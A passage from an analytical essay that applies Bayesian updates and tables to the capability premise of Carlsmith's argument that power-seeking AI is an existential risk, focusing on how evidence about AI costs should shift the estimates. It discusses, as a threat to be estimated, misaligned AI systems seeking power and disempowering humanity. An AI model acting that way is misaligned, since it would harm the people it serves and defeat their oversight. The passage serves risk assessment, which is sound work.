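His 65% already covers both conditions, so multiplying it by a further probability of affordability would count affordability twice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Anyone who splits the premise should check that the product matches the probability they would give the whole premise.

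### An update with illustrative numbers

Suppose P(possible) is 0.9 and P(feasible | possible) is 0.8, so the premise stands at 0.72. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if APS systems are feasible, divided by its probability if they are possible but unaffordable. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Evidence that is four times as likely if the systems are feasible raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The probability of the premise then rises to 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85, where 0.9 is the probability that the systems are possible.

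| Likelihood ratio | P(feasible given possible) | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

A likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of the premise by 13 percentage points, while a ratio of 1.5 raises it by only 5. Choosing a ratio means judging how surprising the evidence would be if APS systems were possible but too expensive. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved the physics calculations for under $3 each. If such a result had a 90% chance of appearing when APS systems are feasible, a ratio of 4 implies that it had only a 22.5% chance when they are unaffordable, and a ratio of 1.5 implies 60%. The lower ratio is easier to defend, since well-defined calculations could be cheap while months-long research projects remain expensive. A ratio of 4 would suit evidence of an agent completing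 such projects without supervision for less than people charge.

Ten results showing a low cost per task should not be treated as independent evidence, because they come from a few models with the same price lists, and most of the tasks are short and easy to check. After seeing two or three of these results, one should expect the rest even if APS systems are unaffordable, so the later ones have likelihood ratios close to 1. Treating all ten as independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of 58 and raise P(feasible | possible) from 0.8 to 0.996, which is too high.

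Evidence about running costs is also weak evidence about building costs. Suppose the 0.8 is the product of a 0.9 chance that someone can afford to build the system and a 0.89 chance that, once built, it is cheap enough to run. A likelihood ratio of 4 then applies only to the 0.89, raising it to 0.97. P(feasible | possible) becomes 0.87, and the probability of the premise becomes 0.79 rather than 0.85.

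### Three errors

A cheap success is evidence both that APS systems are possible and that they are affordable, but the two pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose last year's agent solved 20% of a set of tasks at $10 per attempt, and this year's solves 80% at the same price. The cost per solved task has fallen from $50 to $12.50. It is tempting to count the higher score in favour of possibility and the fourfold fall in cost in favour of feasibility. But the higher score caused the whole fall in cost. The probability of the combined result is

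P(solved and cheap) = P(solved) × P(cheap | solved),

so after using the success to update P(possible), one should use only what the price adds. If APS systems are possible at all, agents will probably learn to do tasks like these whether or not APS systems are affordable. The success rate therefore does little to separate affordable systems from unaffordable ones. The price of an attempt could do so, but it hasn't changed.

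Counting the result twice, with a likelihood ratio of 2 each time, raises P(possible) to 0.95, P(feasible | possible) to 0.89 and the probability of the premise to 0.84. If the likelihood ratio for the price is only 1.1 once the success is known, P(feasible | possible) rises only to 0.81 and the probability of the premise to 0.77.

Another error is to count low cost again under the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith makes this premise conditional on the first, so its probability is for a world where APS systems are already financially feasible. The error is easy to make because he uses "incentives" broadly. His 20% doubt about the second premise comes mainly from the possibility that many tasks don't need planning and strategic awareness, and that collections of specialised systems will do them instead.

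Which cost evidence counts toward the second premise therefore depends on the test used in the first. If the first premise uses the labour test, it already includes an APS system being cheaper than people, so only the system's cost relative to simpler AI remains to be counted. If it uses the affordability test, the comparison with people's pay has not been counted yet and can raise the probability of the second premise.

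Finally, the cost of solved tasks is a biased estimate of the cost of unsolved ones. Suppose ten tasks would cost an agent $1, $2, $4 and so on, doubling up to $512, and the evaluator stops each attempt once it has cost $20. The agent solves the first five, at an average of $6.20. The average for all ten would be $102.30, about 16 times as much.

Statisticians call such data censored. An unsolved task still shows that solving it would have cost more than the cap, so leaving it out discards information. The cost of a task when a model first solves it, after earlier models failed, is a better guide to the price of the next capability. The o3 preview's puzzles, for example, cost thousands of dollars each in the larger run. Averages over everything a new model can do mix these tasks with many that became cheap years ago.

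### How the test and the deadline change the answer

Someone might put P(feasible | possible) at 0.95 on the affordability test, 0.8 on the labour test and 0.5 on a scale test that requires 100,000 copies. If P(possible) is 0.9, the probability of the premise is 0.86, 0.72 or 0.45, respectively. The likelihood ratio also depends on the test, because the cost per solved task bears mainly on the labour test. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) is otherwise very pessimistic about cost, but says that cost is irrelevant for a catastrophic task that an AI has to do only once.

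The deadline matters even more. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, but they thought it had to improve roughly 100,000-fold. At that rate, about 1.36-fold a year, hardware would improve about 460-fold between 2023 and 2043, which is far too little. If the same rate continued, the improvement would reach 100,000-fold by about 2060, ten years before Carlsmith's deadline.

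Over two years, the answer depends on how fast prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that range from 3.23-fold a year, on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold a year, for the fastest token-price series. Over two years, those rates would cut a price about 10-fold and a million-fold. The average in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, 13-fold a year, would cut it 169-fold. A system that costs 1,000 times too much today would therefore still be too expensive in two years at all but the fastest of these rates, although it would easily be affordable by 2070.

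In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) treat the time it takes to make AI affordable as a delay after it becomes capable. They predict when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. To meet their standard for cost and speed, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

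Lifland estimated that reaching this standard, once the other abilities were in place, would take a median of 6.9 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. He assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. This implies about a 21% chance that the delay exceeds two years, but only a 0.2% chance that it exceeds 44 years, the time left until 2070.

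According to a later correction to the forecast, Lifland's estimate would have been 0.7 or 1.9 years with better reasoning, depending on the data. With a median of 14 months, which lies between those figures, and the same relative spread, the chance that the financial clause is still unmet becomes 36% two years after the capability appears and 0.8% after 44 years. The clause would still be a serious obstacle for the earlier deadline, but almost none for the later one.

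But the time for prices to fall starts when APS systems become possible, not today. If that happened in 2068, only two years would remain before the 2070 deadline. P(feasible | possible) is therefore an average over possible arrival dates, and it is higher for people who expect APS systems soon.

Many forecasters now expect highly capable AI well before 2070. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to doubt the financial clause by 2070 unless they expect some cost, such as the cost of checking, never to fall far enough. The clause could matter a great deal for a forecast to the end of 2027. If such a system arrived in mid-2027, Lifland's original distribution would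 give it only about a 46% chance of meeting the superhuman coder's standard for cost and speed by the end of the year.

### The effect on Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The last five multiply to 7.9%, so his total is

P(catastrophe) = 0.079 × P(premise).

| Capability premise | Total |
|---|---|
| 65% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 72% (before the cost evidence) | 5.7% |
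| 77% (likelihood ratio of 1.5) | 6.1% |
| 85% (likelihood ratio of 4) | 6.7% |
| 90% (feasibility certain) | 7.1% |
| 100% (premise certain) | 7.9% |

The stronger update adds one percentage point to the total, and the weaker one adds 0.4. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. When he tries low and high values for all the premises, the total ranges from about 0.1% to 40%. Cost evidence is therefore useful for judging the capability premise, but it can't settle much about the overall risk.

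A change in the capability premise alone also couldn't explain his later estimate of more than 10%. Setting that premise to 100% raises the total to 7.9%, and he would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He must have become more worried about something else as well.

If low cost also raises the incentives premise from 80% to 90%, the total after the stronger update is 7.5% instead of 6.7%. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument that can help catch this error when it comes from double counting. It has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and no separate premise about incentives. Raising the capability premise from 72% to 85% increases the total by about 18% in either version. If the six-premise total grows by more than that, low cost has also been used to raise another premise, and that second increase needs its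 own justification.

The capability premise requires only that the cost of APS systems fall below a threshold, but the fifth premise, about disempowerment, may depend on how far below it the cost falls. If very cheap copies raised the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 50%, the total probability after the stronger update would be 8.4%. But cheap AI would also help people defend themselves against misaligned systems, so it is uncertain whether lower costs would raise or lower the premise's probability.

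### Other estimates of the premise

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Twelve published figures for the capability premise range from 10% to more than 99%, with a median of 70%. No reviewer split the figure into one probability that APS systems will be possible and another that they will be financially feasible. The philosopher David Wallace gave the lowest figure for a technical reason. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. Several others expected progress to take longer.

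The reviewers' disagreement about the overall risk has little to do with this premise. Thorstad and another philosopher, Ben Levinstein, both gave it 75%, but Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002% and Levinstein at 12%.

The superforecasters gave the capability premise 80% but the whole argument only 1%, because they were much more optimistic than Carlsmith about the last three premises. If cost evidence persuaded them to raise the 80% to 90%, their total would rise to about 1.1%.

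Their 80% may be too low for a reason unrelated to cost. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to raise P(possible), although errors over 18 months are only weak evidence about a forecast for 2070.

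Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come closest to publishing a number for P(feasible | possible). They multiply a series of conditional probabilities, including 60% that researchers find the necessary algorithms by 2043, 40% that AI can then learn tasks quickly enough, and 16% that it can do the work for less than $25 an hour. The product is about 0.4%. Without the cost factor, it would be about 2.5%, so their conclusion doesn't rest on cost alone. Their target is also stricter than the capability premise, since the AI must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They explicitly exclude expensive superhuman AI.

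One critic objected that algorithms much more efficient than the brain could make up for expensive hardware, so requiring success at each step separately makes the outcome look too unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each of their probabilities already assumes success at the earlier steps. This makes it correct to multiply them, but such conditional probabilities are hard to estimate well. Someone who imagines that researchers have found the algorithms for human-level AI should also imagine that some of those algorithms are cheap to run.

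The $25 threshold now looks easier to reach than a 16% chance suggests. Today's most capable agents cost roughly $9 to $91 for each hour they run, according to Li and Bye's figures. The price of running leading systems is therefore already in the right range, but these agents can't do nearly all valuable work, so their price doesn't establish what a system that met the full definition would cost.

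*Timelines Forecast* also separates cost from capability, but it estimates how many months pass between a system being capable and being cheap enough to use. Its three medians are 6 months from Jurkovic, 6.9 from Lifland and 13.5 from a group of professional forecasters. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems with the abilities of a superhuman coder would be prohibitively expensive, and that their cost would have to fall 10- to 100-fold before they were cheaper per hour than a human engineer. If costs fell fivefold a year, that would take 1.4 to 2.9 years. He also thought it plausible that developers would keep running costs low throughout, which would make the first such systems cheap.
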